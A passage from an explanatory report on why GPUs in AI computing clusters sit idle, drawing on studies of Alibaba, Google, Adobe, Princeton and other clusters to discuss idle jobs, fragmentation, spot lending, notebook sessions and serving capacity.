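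Gao and colleagues estimate that small changes to code or scripts would fix 84.99% of the issues. The others would need changes to the platform or software libraries. A small change can still be hard to find. The BERT job ran out of memory and crashed at a batch size of 1,024, and the researchers also had to adjust other training settings to keep the model's quality with larger batches. Developers can't easily predict the best batch size before they submit a job, which may be why this issue is so common.

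Gao and colleagues use the category "Unreleased Job" for jobs that do not end promptly after finishing their computation. They found nine such issues, 1.27% of the total. In one, a developer had told the program to sleep for ten minutes after training so that the results could finish uploading. The program had already waited for the upload, so the sleep kept eight GPUs idle needlessly. In other cases, developers used their own code to decide when a job should end, and it failed to detect that the work was finished.

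The count of nine for this problem is probably too low, because the study included only jobs that ended by themselves. It would have excluded any job that finished its work and then held its GPUs until someone noticed and killed it.

### Pauses while a program is loaded

Lei and colleagues analysed 11,791 jobs lasting two hours or more at a university, without selecting for low utilization. The GPUs were deep idle (no program loaded) for 24% of the time the jobs held them, execution-idle (a program loaded but almost inactive) for 15%, and active for 61%.

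Deep idle accounted for 7% of the energy, execution-idle for 10%, and active GPUs for the remaining 83%. Execution-idle used more energy than deep idle in less time because a GPU with a program loaded continues to draw a lot of power, about three times the deep-idle level on the NVIDIA L40S. In a separate test, power was still high after 34 minutes without activity. Lei and colleagues suspect that the GPU keeps its clock speed up so that it can respond quickly when work resumes.

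The measured share of execution-idle time depends on how long a pause must last to count. Lei and colleagues counted pauses of at least five seconds with activity below 5%. They excluded shorter pauses partly because a GPU can take up to half a second to change its clock speed, which makes such pauses too brief to treat as a separate state. By this rule, GPUs were execution-idle for 19% of the time they had a program loaded. The share was 24% with a one-second minimum and 16% with a ten-second minimum. The five-second rule would count the one-second pauses in Princeton's 16-GPU job as active time.

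Half of the 4.6 million execution-idle pauses lasted nine seconds or less, and a tenth lasted more than 44 seconds, but one in a hundred lasted about 14 minutes or longer. The pauses were concentrated in certain jobs, with 15.4% of jobs spending more than half of their loaded time execution-idle.

Lei and colleagues looked for causes by examining up to ten seconds of activity before each pause. They used a program to group similar patterns, then labelled the groups by hand. Heavy PCIe traffic preceded 48% of the pauses. CPUs were also busy then, which fits loading or preparing data. Another 33% followed a burst of computing, and 17% followed heavy network traffic, which could be reads from remote storage or an exchange between servers. In the remaining 2%, the GPUs had been exchanging data over NVLink, a direct connection that many of the cluster's GPUs lack.

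These are percentages of pauses, not of time lost. The researchers also couldn't see the programs' code, so they inferred the causes from timing alone. Still, both their results and Gao and colleagues' diagnoses suggest that data movement is the most frequent reason for a wait. Andersen and colleagues' results suggest that slow storage isn't necessarily the cause, since unpacking and copying the data can take longer than reading it.

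### Why saving energy added delay

Execution-idle time was far more common in jobs that served models than in jobs that trained them. On the university cluster, it accounted for 61% of loaded time and 48% of energy in serving jobs, compared with 13% and 6% in training jobs. A serving job has to keep its model loaded between requests, which arrive unevenly.

Lei and colleagues checked whether this also holds outside universities by using L40S GPUs to replay recorded requests to commercial services for 30 minutes. The GPUs were execution-idle for between 14% of the time, for requests to Alibaba's Qwen chat models, and 76%, for coding requests to Microsoft's Azure. The researchers counted every gap, however short, so these shares are not directly comparable with the cluster's. They also used a single, fairly small model and a fixed number of GPUs, whereas a real operator might switch some off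 in quiet periods.

The researchers tested two ways of saving energy on the Azure coding requests. The first lowered the GPU's clock speed after three seconds of near-inactivity and raised it again when work resumed. Slowing only the computing units cut average power by 22%, and slowing the memory as well cut it by 34%. But the next request then had to wait while the controller detected the activity and restored the speed. The time within which the GPU completed 95% of requests rose from 2.31 to 2.99 seconds with only the computing units slowed, and to 6.03 seconds with the memory slowed as well.

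The second method sent most requests to a few of eight GPUs, leaving the others with little work and a low clock speed. Energy use fell to 56% of its previous level, while average utilization across the eight hardly changed. But requests had to share fewer fast GPUs, so the same 95% measure rose by 80% when four GPUs carried the load and by 93% when two did. An operator could accept these delays more easily for work that nobody is waiting for, such as processing documents overnight, than for a chat service.

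Both methods reduce the electricity bill without freeing GPUs for other jobs. A slowed GPU still has a model in its memory, and in the second test even the lightly used GPUs still handled some requests.

### Jobs that never become ready

A job can also hold GPUs without ever starting to compute. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, looked for such jobs in Alibaba's 2025 trace. They define a job as ready once it has its GPUs, has downloaded its software and has finished starting up. They use the term *ineffective occupancy* for a job that never becomes ready even though its machine has enough GPUs. They found it in 52.70% of the 40.1 million execution records with a readiness label.

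Alibaba's figure counts each record once, whether it describes one GPU for a few minutes or 16 GPUs for a month, so it does not show that half of the company's GPU time was wasted. Offline inference, which runs models on stored data when nobody needs an immediate answer, made up about 80% of the records, and only 42.4% of those became ready. Training jobs made up 7% of the records, and 91.6% of those became ready. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) put offline inference at only about 22% of the workload in their own account of the cluster, *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*.

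They also report that nearly all offline inference ran at low priority, which allows more important jobs to take its GPUs. Some records may therefore describe jobs that lost their GPUs while starting up. Others could reflect failed downloads or faulty programs, and the readiness label does not distinguish between these causes. The label also does not measure GPU activity. It shows that a job never finished starting up, and Zhang and Liao infer from this that the job did no useful work.

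One proposal is for the scheduler to first admit the jobs most likely to become ready. In a simulation of this approach, a trained model predicted readiness from nine attributes, including job type, GPU type and expected duration. Under first come, first served, jobs that never became ready held 43.64% of the simulated cluster's GPUs. Admitting jobs in order of predicted readiness reduced this to 27.15%, and perfect predictions would have reduced it to 18.31%. The simulation assumes that a job's start time does not affect whether it becomes ready, but some of the failed jobs might have become ready on a less crowded machine or network.

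The new order moves jobs that are likely to fail to the back of the queue without fixing them, so it helps only if other jobs need the same GPUs. In simulation, the improvement was 2.4 percentage points when requests equalled the cluster's capacity and 29.8 points when they were two and a half times capacity. In the six-month real trace, recorded requests came to only 43% of the available GPU-hours. The practical gain at Alibaba would therefore depend on how often jobs competed for one type of GPU while other types were free.

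## Why can free GPUs not go to the jobs that are waiting?

Alibaba's 2025 trace helps explain why some jobs cannot start even when a cluster has thousands of free GPUs. It covers six months of work on Alibaba Serverless Infrastructure (ASI), where 81 Alibaba departments share 155,410 GPUs in 37,707 servers. Li and colleagues released it in July 2026 with their study *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*. For each of about 14 million jobs, it records the type of work, the priority, the hardware requested, the waiting and running times, and how heavily the job used the hardware, measured every 20 seconds.

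The trace leaves out the training of the largest foundation models from scratch, which usually runs on separate clusters with the newest GPUs. It also groups all training jobs together, whether they adjust a whole model or a small part of one. Departments cannot request more GPUs than their quota, so the queue does not show how many they wanted.

Large jobs are harder to place than small ones and can wait for hours even when GPUs are free. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a production cluster of 10,365 GPUs at Alibaba in October 2024, tasks that needed eight GPUs waited a median of 4.8 hours, although jobs held only 63–74% of the cluster's A100, A800 and H800 GPUs. Most jobs on ASI barely wait. The median scheduling delay there is one second, and 90% of high-priority tasks start within 101 seconds, but these figures count every task equally and may not reflect how long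 large jobs wait.

### Free GPUs that don't fit the job

Fragmentation is the main technical reason. If a two-GPU job starts on an empty eight-GPU server, smaller jobs can still use the other six GPUs, but a job that needs all eight on one server has to wait. Four servers in this state have 24 free GPUs between them, but none of them can run that job.

Jobs of awkward sizes make this worse. *COMPASS-ABS* (2026), a study of scheduling for training jobs, gives the example of a server with four free GPUs and a new job made up of two five-GPU parts. Neither part fits there, so the scheduler has to put each one on its own empty server. This leaves ten free GPUs across three partly filled servers, but an eight-GPU job fits on none of them.

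A server can also run out of processor cores before it runs out of GPUs. Some of ASI's eight-GPU servers have 192 cores. If six one-GPU jobs reserved 32 cores each, they would take all 192, and no job could start on the other two GPUs. Reserved cores are unavailable to other jobs even when they are idle, and many probably were idle, since median CPU utilization on ASI's servers was 31%.

Li and colleagues measured both effects by counting the idle GPUs that could not serve eight different requests:

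| Request | Share of idle GPUs that could not serve it |
|---|---|
| 1 GPU, 8 cores | 5% |
| 1 GPU, 12 cores | 6% |
| 4 GPUs, 32 cores | 11% |
| 4 GPUs, 48 cores | 14% |
| 4 GPUs, 64 cores | 16% |
| 8 GPUs, 64 cores | 17% |
| 8 GPUs, 96 cores | 22% |
| 8 GPUs, 128 cores | 28% |

A one-GPU job can use any free GPU, so only a lack of CPU cores can block it. Stranded GPUs were the main obstacle for four-GPU requests and for the smallest eight-GPU request. A lack of CPU cores was the main obstacle for the largest request.

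The 28% in the last row is about 9,000 GPUs. The other 72% of idle GPUs could have served that request, so fragmentation inside servers explains a minority of ASI's idle GPUs. The rest had no suitable job to run, or the waiting jobs needed something else those GPUs lacked.

The free GPUs were often a different model from the one that waiting jobs needed. More than 99% of ASI's jobs specify the model they require, compared with 6% in an earlier Alibaba trace. The cluster has GPUs from several vendors, and high-priority jobs held 87% of its NVIDIA A10s but only 43% of a non-NVIDIA model that Li and colleagues call XPU-A. XPU-A's specifications are faster than those of NVIDIA's H20, but with standard software it reached only 80% of the H20's performance on generative models. After Alibaba rewrote parts of that software, high-priority jobs requested 2.5 times as many XPU-As. Better scheduling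 alone would not have achieved this, because users did not want the free GPUs.

### Large jobs and network switches

A job that runs on many servers also depends on the network between them. Each access switch connects a group of 32–64 ASI servers, which together have 256–512 GPUs of the same model. Traffic between groups passes through additional switches with less capacity. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, GPUs under one switch exchanged results with 27% more bandwidth than GPUs under different switches, and users often require all of a job's GPUs to be under one switch.

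To see what this requirement costs, the researchers counted how many large jobs the cluster's free GPUs could accommodate, with 12 cores for each GPU:

| GPU model | 128-GPU jobs, any switches | 128-GPU jobs, one switch each | 256-GPU jobs, any switches | 256-GPU jobs, one switch each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| L20 | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| H20 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 4 |
| XPU-A | 87 | 77 | 42 | 31 |
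| Mixed models allowed | 144 | 94 | 70 | 35 |

Enough A100s were free for eight 128-GPU jobs, but no single switch had 128 free. XPU-A lost far less capacity because so many of its GPUs were unused.

Li and colleagues suggest that letting jobs mix GPU models would ease the problem, but their counts show no extra room from mixing when each job is limited to one switch. The mixed total of 94 in that case is exactly the sum of the four rows above it, as it must be if every switch has only one model. A user still gains by accepting whichever model is free.

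Some users might also do better without the single-switch requirement. A job that spends a fifth of each training step exchanging results would run only about 5% slower if that exchange took 27% longer. It could finish sooner by starting immediately on GPUs spread across several switches than by waiting hours for enough free GPUs on one.

When a large job can use several switches, ASI's scheduler tries to keep it on as few as possible. It scores each possible placement by its entropy:

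H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the job's GPUs under switch i, and a lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a 128-GPU job has an entropy of 0 under one switch, 0.23 if split 120 and 8, and 0.69 if split 64 and 64. The scheduler adds one switch at a time, choosing the one that gives the lowest score. This finds the best placement for a single job, but not necessarily for several jobs that compete for the same switches. Li and colleagues report no figure for the overall benefit.

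Collecting enough GPUs for a large job takes time, and those already collected may sit idle until the last one is free. A scheduler can run short jobs on them in the meantime if they will finish in time, but to predict this it usually has to rely on users' estimates of running time, which can be poor. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* found that on Princeton's cluster, only about 20% of requested times were within a factor of two of the actual running time. About a third of jobs there reached their time limit, though some users intended this, for example in interactive sessions.

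### Moving jobs to empty a server

Operators can recover stranded GPUs by moving running jobs closer together, which is called defragmentation. Suppose a two-GPU job is alone on server A, and servers B and C have one free GPU each. The job doesn't fit on B or C. But if a one-GPU job moves from B to C, B will have two free GPUs. The two-GPU job can then move to B, which frees all of A.

ASI's software looks for such chains of moves. It randomly divides the cluster into groups of 500 servers, searches all the groups at the same time, and tries to empty the servers with the fewest tasks first. It limits the length of each chain and repeats the process for up to five rounds, with new groups each time. When a task moves, its new copy starts before the old one stops, so the service stays available. About 40% of tasks cannot move because their owners have marked them as business-critical.

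ASI's method searches for a plan in less than two minutes, which matters because new jobs keep arriving. An exact method took about five minutes to find the best plan for 25 servers and two days for 100. In a replay of two months of records, ASI's method reduced the number of partly occupied servers by 20.2%. Li and colleagues do not report how much sooner large jobs started as a result.

### Why jobs rarely share a GPU

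Alibaba once relied on jobs sharing GPUs to keep them full. In Weng and colleagues' simulation of PAI, sharing halved the number of GPUs needed. About 80% of requests in July 2020 were for part of a GPU, according to Duan and colleagues. By October 2024, nearly all requests were for whole GPUs.

Li and colleagues give two reasons why few jobs now request only part of a GPU. Jobs on the same GPU can slow each other down, and the available ways of separating them are coarse and inflexible. Generative models also need much more memory than older models, both for their parameters and for the text they are processing, which leaves too little for a second job. The remaining requests are almost entirely for older image-recognition and recommendation models.

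ASI now has almost no fragmentation inside individual GPUs, but computing capacity still goes unused. Online inference tasks there had a median SM utilization of only 6%. Sharing GPUs could recover some of that unused capacity, but it would do little about the many GPUs that owners reserve in full and then leave idle for hours.

### Reserving for the worst day

Users told Li and colleagues that they reserve extra GPUs for daily peaks in traffic, equipment failures, and special events. A hypothetical shopping service might need 20 GPUs at night and 60 in the evening. Its owners might keep another 20 in case a site fails and 40 more for a sales festival. Of these 120 GPUs, 60 would be idle on an ordinary evening and 100 on an ordinary night.

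Li and colleagues call this *defensive reservation*. The spare GPUs are headroom and, like insurance, can be worth their cost even if nobody uses them. Owners also have good reason to keep them, because high-priority jobs on ASI are safe from eviction. If an owner gave up its GPUs at midnight and another high-priority job took them, the owner might not get them back by morning. An owner can lend GPUs safely only to jobs that have to leave on demand.

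### Standby tasks and spot jobs

SpotGPU, ASI's system for lending GPUs, runs jobs at two priorities. High-priority jobs keep their GPUs. Low-priority spot jobs cost less, but the scheduler can stop them when a high-priority job needs the GPUs.

An owner who expects a quiet period marks a task as "Standby" for that time and receives a rebate. SpotGPU redirects the task's incoming requests and replaces its main program with a command that sleeps. This frees the GPUs and cores for a spot job, while the task's container, which holds all its software, stays on the server.

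When the owner needs the GPUs again, SpotGPU signals the spot job to stop. The job has up to 60 seconds to save its work and shut down before the system kills it. Eviction takes 13 seconds on average, and 95% of evictions finish within 48 seconds. SpotGPU then restarts the owner's original program, without waiting for a new server or downloading the software again. The eviction times don't include this restart, so a service that has to load a large model back into GPU memory will take longer to answer its first request.

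Standby capacity peaked at about 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight, and spot jobs used an average of 90% of what owners offered. If the peak is an hourly figure, it equals about 10,000 GPUs, or 6% of the cluster.

Lending free GPUs is riskier for the people who run spot jobs. On the cluster that Duan and colleagues studied, 49.5% of spot runs ended in eviction on average. The rate ranged from 2.3% at quiet times to 93.5% in the late morning of the worst week. If the scheduler evicted a job before the end of its guaranteed time, the operator lost too, because it could not charge for the run.

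Duan and colleagues propose lending only GPUs that their owners are unlikely to need soon. Their system, GFS, forecasts each department's demand, adds a margin for error, and subtracts the total from the cluster's capacity. If a cluster has 1,000 GPUs and the forecasts, including the margin, add up to 750, spot jobs can use up to 250. GFS adjusts this limit every five minutes based on how many spot jobs it has recently evicted and how long others have waited.

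In a simulation with 2,296 A100s, spot jobs queued for an average of about 10 minutes, and 1.2% of runs ended in eviction. When the researchers replaced the forecast with each department's peak from the previous week, the average wait rose to almost three hours and the eviction rate to 8.1%. The gain on the real cluster is harder to judge because Duan and colleagues date both the earlier eviction rate of 49.5% and the rate of below 10% after they introduced GFS to October 2024.

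### Choosing which job to evict

ASI first tries to place a new high-priority task on GPUs that are already free. If it can't, it looks for the server where eviction would destroy the least work. A spot job can restart from its last checkpoint, so it loses only what it has done since then:

preemption cost = GPUs held × time since the last checkpoint

For example, suppose a new task needs four GPUs and could go to any of three servers:

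| Server | Spot jobs to evict | Time since checkpoint | Cost in GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One job on 4 GPUs | 50 minutes | 4 × 50 = 200 |
| B | Two jobs on 2 GPUs each | 10 and 30 minutes | 2 × 10 + 2 × 30 = 80 |
| C | One job on 8 GPUs | 5 minutes | 8 × 5 = 40 |

The scheduler picks server C. It stops a job twice as large as necessary, but that job has just saved its progress. The four leftover GPUs are free for other work.

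The formula leaves out the time an evicted job spends queuing again and reloading. It also penalizes jobs that frequently save their work, because the scheduler is more likely to evict a job with little unsaved work to lose. A job that never saves becomes less likely to be evicted the longer it runs.

Li and colleagues compared their scheduler with a simpler version that evicted spot jobs at random and ignored past evictions when it placed new jobs. The full version shortened the completion time of low-priority tasks by 24% without slowing high-priority tasks. The eviction rule accounts for only part of that gain, since the two versions also placed jobs differently.

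### From 68% to 93% allocated

Li and colleagues credit SpotGPU with raising ASI's average allocation ratio from 68% to 93%. The increase was largest for the least popular hardware. XPU-A's ratio rose from 43% to 90%, while the A10's rose only from 87% to 97%.

The 68% is the share of GPUs that high-priority jobs held during the trace, and the 93% adds the low-priority jobs from the same period. The two figures therefore don't compare the cluster before and after Alibaba introduced SpotGPU. Without SpotGPU, some of the low-priority jobs would probably have run anyway, at full price or on GPUs that happened to be free, so the true effect is likely to be smaller than 25 percentage points.

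Standby probably supplied less than half of the GPUs that spot jobs used. Even at midnight, owners offered GPUs equal to about 6% of the cluster, while spot jobs held 25% on average. Most spot jobs must have run on GPUs that no high-priority job was holding.

The allocation ratio counts a GPU as soon as a job claims it, so the higher ratio does not establish that more of the cluster is in productive use, although the researchers also write that it does. In a hypothetical cluster of 100 GPUs, high-priority jobs hold 68 and spot jobs then take another 25, which raises the ratio from 68% to 93%. The spot jobs add 15 GPUs' worth of work if they keep their GPUs 60% busy, but only 2.5 if they keep them 10% busy.

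Some spot jobs on ASI may have done very little computing. More than half of the executions Zhang and Liao analyzed never became ready to compute, although that figure covers jobs of both priorities. Tasks on Standby do not explain it, because Zhang and Liao did not count them as unready. Duan and colleagues say they designed GFS to raise the allocation rate and left raising utilization to future work. An operator that rents out GPUs has a financial reason to make that choice, since the allocation rate directly affects its revenue.

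Running CPU-only jobs on the spare cores of a GPU server can reduce the use of its GPUs. ASI runs such jobs, and the median SM utilization of its training jobs was 10% lower where the CPU-only jobs used more cores than the GPU jobs did.

### Google's internal market

Google lends idle chips through prices instead of rebates. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that distributes several hundred thousand AI accelerators among teams that train models. Each team receives an income of credits, and software bids on its behalf. Roughly every minute, the system sets a price for each type of chip so that demand matches supply. Each team then receives the number of chips it asked for or the number it can afford, whichever is smaller.

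For example, two teams want 80 chips each, but only 100 are available. One bids 60 credits and the other 40, so at one credit per chip they receive 60 and 40 chips. If a chat service then needs 50 of those chips, the price doubles and the teams keep 30 and 20, without anyone having to decide which team should give up its chips.

Google can lend out chips that would otherwise sit idle because it can take them back within minutes. Some are spare capacity for services with uneven traffic. Others have arrived before the team that ordered them is due to start paying. Over ten weeks, these two sources always added at least about 25% to the market's capacity.

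Sivan and colleagues compared the market with a conventional pool of similar size and the same type of chip, where administrators assigned chips for months at a time. Jobs occupied 93% of the chips in the market and 75% in the conventional pool. In the conventional pool, 33.5% of chips went to jobs that were using spare capacity, regardless of their importance to the company, compared with 5.67% in the market. The teams in the two pools may have had different work to run, so the market may not explain all of the difference.

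The system still has fragmentation because it sells chips as if they were interchangeable, although a 64-chip job may need a connected block of 16 machines. In about 1% of cases, the market allots a team enough chips, but the free ones do not form the right shape. In about 10%, the chips are free elsewhere in the company, not where the job needs them. Jobs are also interrupted somewhat more often than under fixed assignments, so the market handles training but not services that have to answer users.

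Google's occupancy figure has the same limitation as Alibaba's allocation ratio. On ASI, an owner who leaves an idle task running without marking it as Standby only misses a rebate. But in Google's market, a team pays credits for as long as its job occupies the chips, so it has a reason to stop a job it no longer needs, if someone remembers that the job is still running.

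## How often do people hold GPUs they are not using?

A training job normally releases its GPUs when its program ends, but an interactive session holds them until the user closes it or a time limit runs out. This makes interactive sessions the easiest kind of job to leave running.

Most interactive sessions use notebook software, such as Jupyter or Google Colab, in which the user writes code in short blocks called cells and runs them one at a time. A process on a server runs each cell and keeps its variables in memory for later cells. Notebook services usually keep a GPU attached to this process for the whole session. The GPU computes only while a cell that needs it is running, so it is idle while the user reads the output, edits the next cell or goes to lunch.

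### Adobe's notebook sessions

The most detailed figures come from Adobe Sensei, an AI platform whose users choose how many GPUs they want when they open a notebook. In *NotebookOS*, Carver, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed the platform's records from January to October 2021, which cover 545,467 training tasks and 2,826 rented GPU servers. Their usage figures come from readings taken every 15 seconds from June to August.

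Reserved GPUs were idle more than 81% of the time. Nearly 70% of them were never used during the session that reserved them. About three quarters of sessions used their GPUs for at most 5% of the time, and 90% used them for at most 31%.

Ordinary pauses between cells probably explain only a small part of the idle time. The median training task ran for two minutes, and tasks in the same session started a median of five minutes apart. A session that ran tasks at this rate would use its GPUs about 40% of the time. Most of the idle time was therefore probably in sessions that never ran a task, in much longer breaks between tasks, or after a session's last task.

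Some users may have reserved a GPU for work that didn't need one. *LooseLeaf* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,004 AI notebooks from GitHub and Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, and used two language models to label the cells that required a GPU. In 37% of the notebooks, no cell required one. In the rest, a median of 20% of cells did, and the median GPU cell ran for about eight seconds. The data doesn't show whether the notebooks had a GPU attached, so it can't be used to determine how much of Adobe's idle time came from users reserving GPUs they didn't need.

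### How long the sessions lasted

Carver and colleagues give no session durations. They do report how many sessions were open at once, on average 115 in June, 233 in July and 379 in August, which allows a rough estimate:

average session length = average number open ÷ number started per day

The ten months of records contain 3,648 containers, the isolated software environments that sessions ran in, or about 12 new ones a day. If each container was one session and they started at an even rate, the average session lasted about 20 days based on the summer's figures, or 32 days based on August's alone. The average could be quite different if use of the service grew during the year. But sessions can't typically have lasted only a working day, because users would have had to start more than 1,100 eight-hour sessions a day to keep 379 open.

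Other clusters set time limits. CloudBrain-I, a cluster of about 1,100 GPUs at China's Peng Cheng Laboratory, stopped interactive debugging jobs after eight hours. In *Tear Up the Bubble Boom*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2022) studied 328 days of its records from 2020 and 2021 and found that 40% of these jobs came close to the limit or exceeded it. In one job they traced, the user worked for about three hours, with a break of over an hour in the middle. The session then stayed open for another five hours, until the scheduler ended it.

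The MIT SuperCloud had time limits of 12 or 24 hours, depending on what the user requested. Li and colleagues found that jobs that ran until they hit the limit, most of them interactive, made up only 3.5% of GPU jobs but used 18.2% of GPU hours. Interactive jobs of all lengths made up about 4% of GPU jobs, so if nearly all the timed-out jobs were interactive, most interactive sessions ran until the scheduler cut them off.

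| Cluster | Sessions counted | Time limit | Share of the cluster's GPU time | GPU use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Sensei, Jun–Aug 2021 | All notebooks | None reported | All (a notebook service) | Idle over 81% of the time |
| CloudBrain-I, 2020–2021 | Debugging jobs | 8 hours | About 4% | Unused for 78% of GPU time |
| MIT SuperCloud, 125 days (2022 paper) | Jobs that hit the limit, mostly interactive | 12 or 24 hours | 18% | 0% utilization in at least three quarters of jobs |

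The 78% figure for CloudBrain-I is probably too low, because Yang and colleagues counted a GPU as idle only if its memory was also empty. A session with a model loaded therefore counted as in use even when it computed nothing. Still, unused time in interactive sessions was only 3.3% of all GPU time on that cluster, compared with 12% for unused time in other jobs.

Time limits also hide how long people would have left their sessions open. A session that the scheduler stops after eight hours might otherwise have lasted a week. None of these studies reports when the person holding a GPU or an operator first noticed that it was idle, so it is still unknown how long GPUs sit idle before anyone notices.

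The Princeton data are a partial substitute, although they don't separate notebooks from other jobs. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, about 44 jobs (0.6% of the total) ran for more than eight hours without ever using their GPUs, and they took 2.15% of reserved GPU time. If users had reserved every GPU in the cluster for the whole ten days, these jobs would have averaged about 37 GPU-hours each, or a day and a half on one GPU.

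Recent evidence is thin. Lei and colleagues set their two-hour minimum to exclude debugging and interactive sessions, but a notebook left open all afternoon would still be included. Some of the deep idle time they found may therefore come from such sessions, but they don't report how much.

### Why people keep sessions open

Closing a session erases its variables. To continue later, the user has to reload the data, import the software packages and re-run the earlier cells. Wu and colleagues measured this delay under the rules of Modal, a commercial service that by default shuts down a notebook's process after ten idle minutes. Re-running the earlier cells took 46 seconds at the 90th percentile and more than an hour in the worst cases. On Alibaba's ASI cluster, development sessions run longer than any other type of task. According to Li and colleagues, these sessions nearly always have high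 priority so that developers don't lose their work to a sudden eviction.

Users may also hold an idle GPU because it would be hard to get back. At Princeton, the median wait for a single GPU was nearly two hours, so a user who closed a session before an hour's lunch could expect to have to wait for another GPU afterwards. But scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because idle sessions also took a large share of GPU hours on the SuperCloud, where the median wait for one GPU was three seconds.

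Carver and colleagues write that many users leave notebooks idle until the provider reclaims the hardware, to avoid the trouble of shutting them down. They don't measure how many users do this.

### Attaching a GPU only while code runs

Users would have less reason to hold on to a GPU if their session could keep its variables without it. NotebookOS, built by Carver and colleagues, runs three copies of each notebook's process on three different servers, and none holds a GPU permanently. When the user runs a cell, the copies elect one whose server has enough free GPUs. That copy moves the model from main memory to the GPU, runs the cell, transfers the results back and releases the GPU. The three copies then synchronize their variables while the user reads the output. If none of the three servers has enough free GPUs, the user has to wait while the system moves one copy to another server.

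NotebookOS can therefore promise the same GPU to several sessions. It measures this overbooking for each server:

subscription ratio = GPUs requested by all copies on the server ÷ (GPUs in the server × 3)

The formula divides by three because only one of a session's three copies computes at a time. If a server has eight GPUs and hosts four copies that need four GPUs each, its ratio is 16 ÷ (8 × 3), or 0.67. In theory, a ratio of 1 or less across the cluster means every session can get its GPUs on one of its three servers.

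In a test that replayed 17.5 hours of Adobe's records, with up to 90 sessions open, NotebookOS saved 1,188 GPU-hours compared with reserving GPUs for whole sessions. It could assign a GPU immediately in 89.6% of runs. The models in the test, such as BERT and GPT-2, were small enough to load in a fraction of a second.

LooseLeaf, from a team that includes three of the NotebookOS researchers, is designed to do the same for larger models. It saves each session's variables in a store that all servers can reach. While the user edits a cell, it analyses the code to find which variables and packages the cell will need. A cell usually needs only a small part of the session. When 20 to 49 variables were in memory, the median GPU cell needed 11% of them.

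LooseLeaf loads only those variables onto a GPU, before the user presses "Run". Preparing a fresh GPU process takes a median of 0.71 seconds, while users typically spend about ten seconds editing a cell, even when they paste in code from an AI assistant. After the cell runs, LooseLeaf saves whatever changed, which takes a median of 29 milliseconds. The session may keep the GPU for a while, but loses it as soon as another session needs it.

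Wu and colleagues compared four approaches using 24 Kaggle notebooks, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and pauses drawn from Adobe's records:

| Approach | Peak GPUs, 24 sessions | Peak GPUs, 72 sessions | Runs that started within a second, 24 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU reserved for the whole session | 24 | 72 | 100% (assumed) |
| Modal, with a ten-minute idle limit | 24 | 56 | 78% |
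| NotebookOS | 24 | 24 | 65% |
| LooseLeaf | 16 | 24 | 99% |

At most 9 GPUs were running code at once with 24 sessions open, and at most 20 with 72 open. With 24 sessions, LooseLeaf used 43% fewer GPU-hours than reserving GPUs for whole sessions, and the saving rose to 70% with 72. Its advantage over NotebookOS shrank from 55% to 32% over the same range. Delays grew slightly with load, but 96% of runs started within a second with 72 sessions open.

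NotebookOS looks much less responsive here than in its own test, partly because the models were larger. It moves every model in the session to the GPU, even those the cell doesn't need, and copies whole models between servers afterwards. One run in a hundred waited over a minute. Another reason is that the earlier figure of 89.6% measures how often a GPU was free, which is only the first step before the code can start.

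Both sets of savings come from replayed or simulated sessions. Carver and colleagues had not yet installed NotebookOS on Adobe's platform when they published their study.

NotebookOS releases the GPU after every cell, and LooseLeaf can take it back after every cell, so neither system needs to predict whether a user will return. A forgotten session would still use resources, particularly in NotebookOS, which keeps three copies of the session in main memory. In the comparison, these copies prevented the operator from switching off servers that were otherwise idle.

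### Pausing, hoarding and forgetting

On a cluster that reserves GPUs for whole sessions, it matters why a GPU is idle. The holder may be *pausing* and intend to continue soon. They may be *hoarding*, with no immediate use for the GPU but a reason not to release it, such as a long queue. Or they may have *forgotten* the session or left the organisation, so nobody is choosing to keep the GPU.

Suppose three sessions, each with a model loaded, have been idle since noon. One user is in a meeting, another is saving the GPU for an experiment tomorrow, and the third changed jobs last week. At two o'clock, their GPU records are identical. At three, the first user runs a cell, so an analyst can now classify that gap as a pause. The second user's gap will look like a longer pause if they run the experiment in the morning, but like the third user's abandoned session if they cancel it.

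An analyst can tell from a trace of GPU activity whether an idle period ended in more work, but only in retrospect. The length of the gap is a weak guide to whether the user will resume work. The CloudBrain-I user returned after 68 minutes. In the LooseLeaf comparison, about a fifth of runs came after Modal's ten-minute limit would have closed the session, so an automatic shutdown rule like Modal's also cuts off people who are still working.

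Yang and colleagues attribute part of the idle time on CloudBrain-I to users who forgot to stop their sessions, and cite the 40% of sessions that reached or approached the time limit. That 40% would also include sessions that users kept open on purpose or that were still running code. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* is more cautious about Princeton's idle jobs, and suggests that users either requested a GPU by accident or reserved one they turned out not to need. The "Unreleased Job" cases at Microsoft would look similar in a trace, but they happened because the code failed to end the job.

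Queue times offer some evidence of why a cluster's users hold idle GPUs. At Princeton, a replacement GPU took hours or days to get, which gave users a reason to hoard. SuperCloud users could get another within seconds, so they were more likely to be keeping their variables in memory or to have forgotten the session.

To classify a single session, an operator would need other records, such as the time of the last keystroke, whether the notebook is still open in a browser, and whether the user still works there. Asking the holder is the simplest method, but even that could be difficult on CloudBrain-I, where research group members sometimes shared one account and students regularly joined and left.

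## How idle are the GPUs that serve models?

A program that serves a model keeps its GPUs between bursts of work, as an open notebook does, but it is meant to wait because it has to be ready when a request arrives. It computes only when someone sends a request, whereas a training job always has another batch to process.

### Why serving needs spare capacity

An operator could keep a serving GPU busy by letting requests queue, but users would notice the delay. In an example from *ConServe* (Qiao, Anzai and colleagues, 2024), a chatbot might promise that 99% of answers start within 1.5 seconds and that 99% of later tokens follow within a tenth of a second.

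To measure how much capacity such promises leave unused, they ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100 at different loads. At 5,000 tokens a second, roughly the peak in a sample of ChatGPT traffic from a university campus, answers still started quickly enough. At 2,000 tokens a second, the average in that sample, more than 70% of the GPU's capacity was unused. Capacity here means the highest load the GPU can handle at all. It must be above 6,600 tokens a second for more than 70% to be unused at 2,000, so even the peak load used no more than about three quarters of it.

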